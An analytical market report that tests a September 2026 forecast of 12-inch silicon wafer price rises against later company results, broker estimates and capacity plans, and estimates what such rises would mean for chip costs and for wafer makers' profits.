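Ordinary memory adds to demand for polished wafers. DRAM was still scarce in October, when the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya called the market severely undersupplied, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nanya Technology expects DRAM prices, margins to rise in Q4* (2026). High memory prices let memory makers pay more for wafers, as they did in 2017.

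Packaging is a smaller source of demand, but it is growing quickly. If every CoWoS wafer had a full silicon interposer, the increase from 117,000 to 200,000 wafers a month would add about 110 MSI a year, or 0.8 percent of world shipments. Interposers have much coarser wiring than processors, so they probably do not need the flattest and cleanest wafers. That would make them a useful source of orders for the older lines SUMCO was struggling to fill.

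Bonding may matter more than interposers for wafer demand. Makers of some newer flash memory put the storage cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then join the two face to face, so each finished wafer uses two blank ones. In its third-quarter figures, SEMI said bonding and advanced packaging supported demand for 12-inch polished wafers, but it did not give volumes for either (Evertiq, *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens*, 2026).

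Every epitaxial wafer starts as a polished wafer, so demand alone cannot explain the difference between the two forecasts. If chipmakers compete for polished wafers, wafer makers will turn some into epitaxial wafers only if the extra layer still adds profit. A shortage at the polishing stage should therefore raise both prices by about the same amount, which is a larger percentage of the cheaper polished wafer's price.

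The lower starting price is probably the main reason the survey's two percentages differ, and demand from memory and packaging is the more likely reason for prices to rise at all. Both conclusions are inferences, and the published accounts of the survey do not explain the difference.

### What would weaken demand

A cut in data-centre spending is the most obvious risk. If accelerator shipments stayed flat in 2027 instead of growing by 44.9 percent, world wafer demand would grow by around 2.7 percent instead of 5.7 percent. New plants in Texas, Italy, Singapore and China could probably meet that much growth.

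An actual fall in servers' wafer use would be worse for wafer makers. Servers take about 24 percent of wafer area, so a 20 percent drop would reduce total demand by almost 5 percent. That is more than the shortage GlobalWafers expected in 2017. Chipmakers would also use up the extra wafers they had bought, which would reduce orders further.

If servers needed less memory, memory would become cheaper and phone and PC makers could build more devices, which would make up for part of the lost wafer demand. Recovering the 10 percent of wafer use that phones and PCs were expected to lose in 2026 would add about 3 percent to world demand. The recovery would take time, because memory makers would have to convert lines and phone buyers would have to return. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the Chinese foundry SMIC, expected phone demand to keep falling, according to *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (张,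 2026).

Polished wafers would be more exposed than epitaxial ones, as in the slump of 2023, because they depend more on memory.

Wafer demand could also weaken even as AI spending grows. If the yield of HBM dies rose from 70 to 80 percent, the B300 in the worked example would need about 8 percent less silicon in total. Denser memory would have a similar effect.

Zhao said the industry generally expects chipmaking capacity to be very tight from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028. He thought that after mid-2028 the supply of AI-related memory might roughly match demand, while processors and their supporting chips could remain scarce. New memory plants would need more wafers at first, but their output would also lower memory prices and reduce the profits that make memory makers willing to pay more for polished wafers. A customer that signs a three-year agreement starting in 2027 would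 still be paying the agreed price in 2029.

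## October to December 2026: what has been reported since

GlobalWafers, Xi'an ESWIN and 沪硅产业 (NSIG) have all since pointed to higher wafer prices, but none has given a percentage. Five Taiwanese brokers expect price rises of 10 to 20 percent in 2027, at most half the increase forecast for polished wafers in the September survey.

### Shipments

Wafer makers shipped 3,756 MSI in the third quarter of 2026, according to SEMI figures reported by Evertiq. That was 13.4 percent more than a year earlier and 5.1 percent more than in the second quarter. Four quarters at this pace would total 15,024 MSI, 2 percent above the 2022 record.

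SEMI credited both AI and a recovery in industrial demand. The two overlap, because the industrial growth came partly from power supplies for AI servers, along with robotics and general-purpose industrial chips.

The total covers wafers of every size and type, so it does not show how much of the growth was in 12-inch polished wafers. ESWIN, which makes only 12-inch wafers, sold 3.31 million in the third quarter, 68 percent more than a year earlier, according to 证券时报's *西安奕材三季报扭亏为盈！AI需求拉动12英寸硅片供需趋紧 涨价订单锁定2027年量价*. The increase is about 147 MSI, or a third of the world's growth if SEMI's total includes all of ESWIN's wafers. Demand is clearly strong, but at least one maker could still add supply quickly.

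SEMI's annual forecast, published on October 21, puts 2026 shipments at 14,420 MSI, the second-highest total ever. SEMI also expects growth in every year from 2027 to 2029, according to a machine-written summary by DoNews. A year earlier, SEMI had expected the next record in 2028. At the steady growth rate implied by the new forecast, shipments would set a record in 2027 and be about 5 percent higher that year than under the earlier forecast, a difference equivalent to about 530,000 12-inch wafers a month. A decline in 2027, which was SEMI analyst Sungho Yoon's base case in April 2025, now looks unlikely.

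The forecast also implies that growth is slowing. Shipments in the first three quarters came to 10,604 MSI, which leaves 3,816 MSI for the fourth, only 1.6 percent more than in the third. But the forecast probably leaves out some wafers that the quarterly figures include, because SEMI's figure of 11.8 percent growth for 2026 is correct only if 2025 shipments were about 75 MSI lower than its published total. Fourth-quarter growth may therefore be closer to 4 percent.

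Wafer shipments jumped in 2021, but long-term agreements held prices down. The contracts that makers have signed for 2027 are therefore better evidence of that year's prices than shipment volumes are.

### ESWIN's agreed increases

On October 19, ESWIN said it had finished negotiating the current round of price increases with its main customers, which is the closest thing to a signed price for 2027. 证券时报 reports that contracts in the trade usually last one year and fix both volume and price. By the end of 2025, ESWIN had settled most of the orders it delivered in the first nine months of 2026, so the new prices will take effect in 2027.

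The statement does not give the size of the increases or how they differ between polished and epitaxial wafers. It also covers only the main customers, whereas according to the article's headline, orders at higher prices lock in all of 2027.

ESWIN's accounts fit this timing. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.06 billion yuan, or about 321 yuan (a little under $50) per wafer, compared with 320 yuan a year earlier. The average barely changed even though epitaxial wafers, ESWIN's most expensive product, grew from about 20 to 31 percent of sales, so prices for each type of wafer probably fell. If an epitaxial wafer costs twice as much as ESWIN's other wafers, the price of each type must have fallen by about 6 percent.

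The effect of a 40 percent increase depends on the starting price. ESWIN's 2026 prices date from late 2025, close to the bottom of the market, so even a large percentage increase could leave its wafers cheap by 2022 or 2023 standards. An established maker whose customers still pay pandemic-era contract prices would start from a higher price.

ESWIN also reported a net profit of 441 million yuan (about $65 million) for the quarter, but this had little to do with wafer prices. Excluding one-off items, it lost 153 million yuan, or 14 percent of revenue. If costs and volumes stayed the same, raising prices by an average of about 14 percent would eliminate that loss. ESWIN could therefore benefit greatly even if prices in its 2027 contracts rise much less than the September forecast.

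### GlobalWafers' results and guidance

GlobalWafers' third-quarter revenue was 14.87 billion Taiwan dollars (about $470 million), according to DIGITIMES's *環球晶前3季EPS近2025全年 德州新廠出貨創高、在地需求超越產能* (2026). That was 2.3 percent less than in the second quarter and 2.6 percent more than a year earlier. Net profit fell about 60 percent from the previous quarter, to 1.5 billion Taiwan dollars.

三立新聞網 attributes the drop in net profit to the Novara fire and the cost of new plants. But gross margin fell by only 0.7 percentage points, to 20 percent, so gross profit fell by roughly 0.2 billion Taiwan dollars, while net profit fell by more than 2 billion. Makers normally count a plant's depreciation as a production cost, which reduces gross profit, so higher depreciation cannot explain much of the fall in net profit from the previous quarter. Fire losses recorded elsewhere in the accounts, or second-quarter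 gains that did not recur, are more likely causes.

GlobalWafers chair Doris Hsu said revenue would have grown by a double-digit percentage without the fire, according to ETTV America's *矽晶圓春燕到？環球晶估再擴產 台勝科產能滿載* (2026). This would mean the fire cost the company at least 12 percent of a quarter's revenue. That looks high, since an older estimate put the whole 8-inch line at 10 percent. Even if revenue had grown 10 percent from the second quarter, it would have been only about 15 percent higher than a year earlier, while the industry shipped 13.4 percent more wafer area. Unless GlobalWafers' volumes grew much more slowly than the market's, its prices had hardly risen by September.

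On November 3 Hsu said the company's average selling price should be higher from the first quarter of 2027 than in the fourth quarter of 2026. An increase of either 2 percent or 40 percent would fit this guidance. Hsu also said the increase would not be uniform, because prices would depend on the product, supply and demand, the customer and the renewal date. This agrees with the survey's general picture of widely varying increases but does not confirm any of its figures.

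On September 1, before the survey appeared, Hsu told reporters that GlobalWafers had almost finished price talks with some customers but that company policy prevented it from disclosing the size of the increases, according to ETtoday's *環球晶徐秀蘭：矽晶圓未來兩年拚雙位數成長 看好量價齊揚* (2026). Hsu expected the wafer industry to grow by a double-digit percentage in each of the next two years, through both higher prices and higher volumes. If volumes grow by 5.7 percent a year, as SEMI's forecast implies, average prices need to rise by only about 4 percent a year to bring growth to 10 percent, though Hsu may have had a larger increase in mind.

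GlobalWafers also disclosed that Micron's $500 million will take the form of a ten-year convertible bond, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. It plans to issue up to $500 million, slightly more than its quarterly revenue, and Micron will be the only buyer.

GlobalWafers repays a convertible bond in cash or shares, rather than in wafers as with a prepayment, so the amount does not indicate the wafer price the two companies have agreed. The bond may give Micron some protection against price increases. If wafers become much more expensive, GlobalWafers' shares will probably rise, and Micron could recover part of the extra cost by converting the bond.

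### Makers still waiting for higher contract prices

NSIG, one of China's largest wafer makers, had less to report than ESWIN. On November 20, two months after the September forecast, it said that wafer prices in China had gradually bottomed out since the first half of the year and that prices of some products were clearly recovering, according to Yicai's *沪硅产业：部分产品价格修复趋势明显* (2026). NSIG said the recovery gave it more room in price talks and that it would try to write the increases into later agreements and orders.

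ESWIN and NSIG sell to many of the same Chinese chipmakers, but other differences between them may explain the contrast. ESWIN says it is the first- or second-largest supplier of 12-inch wafers to China's leading memory makers, which can afford to pay more. NSIG also makes smaller wafers, and its statement covered wafers in general. NSIG may also have negotiated later in the year.

SUMCO's reluctance to sign at current prices seems to be part of a wider pattern. According to the title of a second note from November 12 by Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee, wafer producers see tighter supply but rule out imminent long-term agreements.

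Taken literally, this conflicts with a survey about new long-term agreements for 2027. The most likely explanation is that people in the trade use "long-term agreement" for contracts of different lengths. ESWIN's usually last one year, SUMCO's pandemic agreements lasted five, and Micron's with GlobalWafers is to last ten. Makers could be raising prices in annual contracts while refusing to commit to those prices for longer. In that case, many of the long-term prices in the survey would be open to negotiation again for 2028 and could fall or rise.

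Lee's sales forecast also suggests that prices will rise only modestly. He expects SUMCO's sales to grow by 8.4 percent a year over five years, slightly more slowly than the wafer market. If volumes across the market grow at SEMI's rate of 5.7 percent, average prices would rise by about 3 percent a year, or around 15 percent over the five years. The two forecasts cover different years, but a lasting 40 percent rise across the market would be hard to reconcile with them.

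### Spot prices

According to a September Cailianshe report on the financial portal 中财网, analysts expected spot prices to exceed existing contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026.

The evidence since then is limited and mixed. On October 1, a Taiwanese broker said that spot and contract prices were both rising, according to 三立新聞網. On November 4, the analyst Ji Weiming (紀緯明) saw little room for either to rise further that quarter because some of GlobalWafers' long-term agreements had not yet expired, according to 蘇 (2026) in *華邦電出貨暴增67%、環球晶拚賺18元、PC半導體為何逢逆風？*. Ji expected contract prices to change in 2027 instead.

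Unexpired agreements can hold down the spot price as well as the contract price, because a customer with such an agreement does not need to buy wafers on the spot market, at least until it has used up its contracted quantity. Deliveries that SUMCO's customers postponed during the slump would have the same effect.

If Ji is right, spot prices would have had to almost catch up with contract prices by September to pass them in the fourth quarter. Nomura's estimates suggested this would take a further rise of about 10 percent in the second half of the year. Neither Nomura nor Ji gave a spot price, so it remains unconfirmed whether spot prices passed contract prices.

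Three of the five largest makers had already sent customers letters announcing price increases in July, according to 三立新聞網's *晶圓需求大增！「3檔」漲價循環啟動* (2026). These letters show only what the makers want to charge. The same article reports that analysts expected demand to exceed supply only in the second half of 2027. On that timing, a customer signing in late 2026 would be paying to guard against a shortage that had not started, and would have good reason to resist a 40 percent increase.

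### Lower expectations among brokers

The brokers KGI, President, CTBC, Capital and Fubon expect wafer prices to rise by 10 to 20 percent in 2027, according to 三立新聞網. All five lowered their target prices for GlobalWafers' shares in early November.

KGI, which is on the list, was probably the source of September's forecast that GlobalWafers' average 12-inch price would rise by 32.6 percent. If so, it had become much less optimistic in six weeks. From the September starting price of $92, an increase of 10 to 20 percent would bring the average to between $101 and $110, compared with $122 in the earlier forecast.

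The brokers' range may not contradict the survey. 三立新聞網 does not specify in its summary whether the range applies to new contracts or to all wafers sold. If it is an average across all wafers sold, new contracts priced 40 percent higher would produce that range if they covered between a quarter and a half of the volume. If it applies only to new contracts, the brokers expect far smaller increases for polished wafers than those in the survey.

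Investors also became more doubtful. GlobalWafers' closing share price fell from 1,085 Taiwan dollars around the start of October, when one broker had a target of 1,400, to 564 on November 5. Taiwanese chip shares were falling generally, so only part of the drop reflects investors' views about wafers.

One broker instead raised its target after the third-quarter results, from 550 to 760 Taiwan dollars. It cited the recovery at Novara, more output from Texas and new long-term agreements. The new target was still little more than half the 1,400 that another broker had published in October, and it depended on contracts whose prices GlobalWafers had not disclosed.

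Earnings forecasts for 2026 have proved too high. GlobalWafers earned 15 Taiwan dollars per share in the first nine months, and Ji thought it might earn 18 for the full year. That would be less than most analysts expected in July and little more than half of KGI's forecast. The fire accounts for some of the shortfall, but forecasts for 2027 and 2028 that assume a rapid rise in profits deserve caution.

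### New supply

GlobalWafers' Texas plant will add more wafers than its original plans suggested. ETTV America puts the first phase's capacity at about 300,000 wafers a month, 50 percent more than one-sixth of the capacity planned for all six phases. DIGITIMES reported that the plant's shipments reached a record in the third quarter and that local demand exceeded its capacity. At full output, the Texas plant and the new line at Novara could supply about 60 percent of the growth that SEMI's forecast implies for 2027.

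The company is now planning the second phase. Wafer Works is also expanding, and expects a plant in Erlin, in central Taiwan, to raise its 12-inch capacity to about 100,000 wafers a month by mid-2027. Formosa Sumco, SUMCO's Taiwanese affiliate, can add less supply because its new 12-inch plant is already full.

ESWIN plans the largest expansion. It expects its second factory in Xi'an to reach 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a third, in Wuhan, to start production in June 2027, ahead of schedule. By 2029 it aims to make 1.8 to 2 million wafers a month, up from just over 1 million now. The added output could meet 40 to 50 percent of the growth in world shipments that SEMI forecasts between 2026 and 2029.

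Little of this new capacity will arrive in time to affect the 2027 contracts. According to 证券时报, a 12-inch line takes 18 months to build and more than 24 months after that to reach full production. But the expansions make several years of steep price increases less plausible, because customers that sign in 2028 will have more suppliers to choose from.

### How chipmakers have responded

Chipmakers are building production lines that will require more wafers. SEMI expects 23 new 12-inch chip production lines to begin operating in 2027, up from 13 in 2026, according to DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球12英寸晶圆厂设备支出达1490亿美元* (2026). SEMI also expects spending on equipment for 12-inch chip plants to rise by 31 percent in 2026, to $149 billion. A new line starts with test wafers and takes time to reach full capacity, so the lines that open in 2027 will probably raise wafer demand most in 2028 and later.

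Topco, a Taiwanese distributor of chipmaking materials, said in October that its customers' advanced, memory and older production lines were all close to full, as 林 (2026) reported in *崇越科技Q3營收季增13.6％ 創單季新高*. Full older lines help wafer makers such as SUMCO, which had been struggling to fill its capacity for ordinary wafers. Topco's wafer sales grew by a double-digit percentage, but this doesn't necessarily mean that prices had risen, because industry volumes alone grew by 13.4 percent.

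PC demand remains weak. Ji reported that makers of PC chips planned to buy 5 to 10 percent less in the fourth quarter than in the third, and expected their business in 2027 to be flat or fall by up to 20 percent.

Some buyers are securing supply or widening their choice of suppliers. Micron has secured supply through its bond and ten-year agreement. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, bought its first small batches of test wafers from ESWIN in the first half of 2026. ESWIN's customers also include Samsung, TSMC, Micron and the Japanese flash maker Kioxia, though chipmakers outside China still buy most of their wafers from the established companies. ESWIN is still working to get its wafers qualified by foreign customers for use in saleable chips, so these purchases will give those customers little bargaining power in 2027. The purchases could give them more in the following round of contracts,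 particularly if ESWIN develops polished wafers for HBM.

Foundries may also be able to pass on part of the cost to customers. UMC, a large Taiwanese foundry, expects to raise its average prices by about 10 percent in 2027, according to 三立新聞網.

### Checking the forecast claim by claim

The evidence so far supports the direction of the September forecast much better than its size. The prediction about spot prices is the most doubtful. The figures for each type of wafer cannot be checked until makers or their customers disclose more about the new contracts.

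| Claim in September | Evidence by early December | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12-inch contract prices will rise in 2027 | ESWIN has agreed increases with its main customers, and GlobalWafers expects a higher average price | Largely confirmed |
| New contracts for polished wafers will cost at least 40 percent more | Five brokers expect wafer prices to rise 10 to 20 percent, possibly on average | Untested, with lower outside estimates |
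| New contracts for epitaxial wafers will cost 15 to 25 percent more | The brokers' range overlaps with this one but does not separate the two products | Untested |
| Some second-tier customers will pay over 50 percent more | GlobalWafers says increases will differ between customers | Untested |
| Spot prices will pass contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 | One analyst saw little room for spot prices to rise further that quarter | Unconfirmed and doubtful |
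| Prices could keep rising in 2028 | SEMI expects shipments to keep growing, but ESWIN and others are adding capacity | Too early to test |

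## What a 40 percent rise would do to the cost of chips

A 40 percent rise would add about $37 to a $92 wafer, the average 12-inch price that one broker estimated for GlobalWafers in 2026. That increase is about a quarter of a percent of what a foundry charges for a wafer of AI processors. The cost of chips made on older processes would rise proportionally more, but probably by only 1 to 2 percent.

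The $37 is an approximation for all 12-inch wafers. For Lion Microelectronics' polished wafers, which average about $50, a 40 percent rise would add only $20. The survey's smaller percentage for epitaxial wafers may come to a similar amount in dollars.

### The added cost per processed wafer

Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives unofficial prices of around $15,000 for a processed wafer at 4 or 5 nm, $18,500 at 3 nm and more than $30,000 at 2 nm. A later Taiwanese report cited by PhoneArena puts 3 nm wafers at $25,000 to $27,000. Nvidia's B300 processors use a 4 nm-class process.

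Memory makers sell finished chips, so the closest equivalent is their revenue per wafer. Samsung's memory sales reached 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*), or about $97 billion at an assumed 1,450 won to the dollar. Its share of DRAM revenue was 38.3 percent (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). If its share of memory wafers was the same, and memory makers take 52 percent of the 9.9 million 12-inch wafers that the world's chip plants can process each month, Samsung would have used about 5.9 million wafers in the quarter and earned roughly $16,000 from each. Even if the true figure were half that, $37 would be less than 0.5 percent of it.

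Memory was much cheaper in 2025, when Samsung's memory sales totaled 104.1 trillion won, or about $3,000 per wafer if it used wafers at the same rate.

Foundries rarely disclose prices for older processes, so the table's figure of $2,500 per wafer is an assumption. The rise would be 1 percent of the price of a $3,700 wafer and 2 percent of the price of an $1,850 one.

| Processed wafer | Price or revenue per wafer | Share added by $37 |
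|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2 nm | $30,000 | 0.12% |
| TSMC, 3 nm | $18,500 to $27,000 | 0.14% to 0.20% |
| TSMC, 4 or 5 nm | $15,000 | 0.25% |
| Samsung memory, third quarter of 2026 | about $16,000 | 0.2% |
| Samsung memory, 2025 | about $3,000 | 1.2% |
| Older process | $2,500 (assumed) | 1.5% |

### The added cost per AI accelerator

An accelerator like the B300 uses about 0.39 of a wafer, so the rise would add a little over $14 to its cost. The HBM memory dies account for $9.60 of this, the interposer for $2.30, the two processor dies for $1.90 and the HBM base dies for $0.60. Depending on yields, the total would be between $12 and $19. The accelerator's share of the server's ordinary memory would add another $2 or $3.

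Accelerators of this class sell for tens of thousands of dollars. If one costs $40,000, the higher wafer price adds about 0.04 percent, far too little to affect how many a data-centre company buys. The memory's price matters much more to the company, since TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise by 122 percent in 2027.

### Which buyers are most exposed

Small companies selling cheap chips made on older processes are the most vulnerable. They usually buy processed wafers from a foundry, so they would pay more only if the foundry passed the rise on. If a $2,500 processed wafer yields 5,000 small chips, each chip costs 50 cents, and the rise would add about 0.7 cents. That is a small increase, but these companies have less room to absorb extra costs. According to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), Taiwanese chip designers find it hardest to raise prices on low-end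 chips, and some would rather drop products or leave certain markets than absorb a full foundry increase.

Smaller chipmakers that buy blank wafers themselves may face a larger increase, because the survey forecasts rises of over 50 percent for some second-tier customers. A 50 percent rise would add $46 to the cost of a $92 wafer, or 1.8 percent of sales if the chipmaker's processed wafers sell for $2,500. A chipmaker with a long-term agreement would pay nothing extra until the agreement ended.

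Memory makers would pay the most in total, but they can easily afford it in the current market. If Samsung paid $37 more for each of its 5.9 million memory wafers, its costs would rise by about $220 million a quarter. That is about 0.3 percent of the operating profit its chip division made in the third quarter of 2026, which was 106.5 trillion won, or about $73 billion.

Higher wafer prices would also give memory makers little reason to raise their own prices. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 270 percent above its 2025 average, 박 reports, while wafer prices had barely moved. The danger for them is a wafer contract that outlasts the boom. If revenue per wafer fell back to its 2025 level, the same $37 would equal 1.2 percent of sales, when profits would probably be small anyway.

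High profits don't oblige memory makers to pay their suppliers more. ETNews examined five listed companies that supply memory materials to Samsung and SK Hynix and found an average operating margin of 15.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung's was 52.2 percent. Gas and etchant suppliers sold more during the boom but gained little extra profit. A wafer maker can expect a larger share of the boom's profits only if its customers fear running out of wafers.

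### What wafer makers would earn

An increase that barely affects chipmakers would transform wafer makers' profits. GlobalWafers' production costs were about 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many of those costs, such as depreciation and staff, stay the same whatever a wafer sells for. If volumes and costs did not change, all the extra revenue would become gross profit:

| Rise in average price | Gross margin | Increase in gross profit |
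|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | None |
| 10% | 27% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 100% |
| 40% | 43% | 200% |

If GlobalWafers raised prices 40 percent on only a third of its volume, its gross profit would rise by about two-thirds. Rising costs would reduce that gain. If production costs rose 5 percent, a 10 percent price rise would lift the gross margin to only about 24 percent.

SUMCO's operating loss in the second quarter was about 1 percent of sales. If its average price had been 10 percent higher, its operating margin would have been about 8 percent.

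The same calculation helps explain why a wafer maker might hold out for a high price. If GlobalWafers charged 40 percent more and lost a tenth of its orders, its gross profit would still more than double, even if it saved nothing by making fewer wafers. A 10 percent price cut would halve its gross profit at the current margin.

At 2026 volumes of roughly 105 million 12-inch wafers a year, a $37 increase per wafer would bring wafer makers about $3.9 billion in extra annual revenue, a third of the wafer industry's 2025 revenue. Samsung's chip division makes that much operating profit in about five days at its third-quarter pace.

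### Foundry price rises for 2027

Foundries are also raising the price of processed wafers. In June 2026 TSMC told clients that it would raise prices for its 7 nm and newer processes, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports that chip designers then received notices of price increases on older processes, starting in January 2027.

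On July 21 the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei put TSMC's price increases for 2027 at 5 to 10 percent. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, reports that they cover its 28, 16 and 12 nm processes as well as its advanced ones. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports a further premium of 10 to 15 percent for high-performance computing customers that want more capacity than they originally ordered.

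By November, Taiwanese chip designers expected increases of 10 percent to more than 20 percent from the first quarter of 2027, TechSpot reported. TrendForce forecast 5 to 20 percent across the foundry industry. These figures cover several foundries, so they do not necessarily mean TSMC had doubled its planned increase. If the designers cannot pass the cost on, their gross margins could fall by 4 to 5 percentage points.

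Wafer costs could explain only a small part of TSMC's increase on advanced processes. Ten percent of a $15,000 processed wafer is $1,500, and the $37 rise is 2.5 percent of that. For older processes the share could be much larger:

| Price of processed wafer | Foundry increase | Increase in dollars | Share explained by $37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 5% | $750 | 5% |
| $15,000 | 10% | $1,500 | 2.5% |
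| $2,500 (assumed) | 5% | $125 | 30% |
| $2,500 (assumed) | 10% | $250 | 15% |
| $2,500 (assumed) | 20% | $500 | 7% |

A foundry may add a profit margin when it passes on a cost. If it charged customers $74 to cover a $37 rise, the shares in the table would double. But the table also assumes that the foundry pays the full 40 percent on every wafer, which is unlikely while older contracts remain in force. The timing also suggests that wafers played a limited role in TSMC's price increases, because TSMC announced them to clients months before the September forecast.

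TSMC's reported reasons for raising chip prices are more expensive materials and equipment and the cost of building plants abroad, according to 中央社's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026). Blank wafers are only one of those materials. Chen also lists sputtering targets (metal sources for coating wafers), helium and electronic-grade chemicals among the materials rising in price.

Strong demand gives foundries another reason to charge more. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter, which was not enough to meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). At $18,500 per wafer, the 15 percent increase expected for the second half of 2026 would add $2,775, or 75 times the $37.

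Culpium's sources said TSMC managers had told staff that the company saw memory makers benefiting from higher prices and wanted to do the same. TSMC described its pricing to Nikkei as "strategic, not opportunistic". *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) reported that TSMC was considering raising prices in stages to limit the burden on customers. Both accounts are compatible with TSMC having higher costs and enough bargaining power to recover more than those costs.

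TrendForce expects the steepest foundry price increases on 8-inch wafers, which the September forecast does not cover, so the price of 12-inch wafers cannot explain those increases.

### If wafers run short

A wafer shortage would cost a chipmaker far more than a price rise. Samsung would lose about $16,000 in sales, at third-quarter prices, for each memory wafer it could not start for lack of a blank disc. A 1 percent shortage would cut its quarterly sales by about $970 million, more than four times the added expense if every wafer cost $37 more. Most of the lost sales would be lost profit, because Samsung would still have to cover depreciation and staff at an idle plant.

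The price rise would cost a chipmaker earning $16,000 per wafer as much as losing about 0.2 percent of its output, compared with about 1.5 percent for one earning $2,500 per wafer. Memory makers therefore have more reason than makers of cheap chips to accept a large price increase in return for guaranteed supply.

If all memory makers ran short at the same time, memory prices would rise and make up for some or all of their lost sales. Phone, PC and server makers would then bear much of the cost. A memory maker that ran short alone would lose business to its competitors.

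Samsung has another reason to secure its wafer supply. According to 华尔街见闻's *三星电话会* (2026), it is negotiating five-year rolling agreements with ten large technology companies, which would make substantial prepayments, and it plans to commit 60 to 70 percent of its capacity to multi-year contracts. A wafer shortage could leave it unable to deliver memory that customers had already partly paid for.

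Evidence from Samsung and TSMC suggests that the capacity of chip plants, rather than the supply of blank wafers, limited production in 2026. 박 reports that Samsung's memory lines ran for 100 percent of the available time from January to September. If they had been short of wafers, they would have been idle for some of that time. In July, Samsung's memory chief, Jaejune Kim, said memory was in short supply because building a plant and starting production takes more than three years. TSMC was also short of processing capacity for 3 nm chips.

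The title of Sean's article on HBM prices refers to wafers running short, but this probably means memory makers' capacity to process wafers.

Blank wafers could limit chip production later, as new chip plants open. Kim expected memory to be even scarcer in 2027 than in 2026, with no significant new supply before 2028. Samsung could protect itself against a wafer shortage for $37 per wafer, a small cost even if no shortage came.
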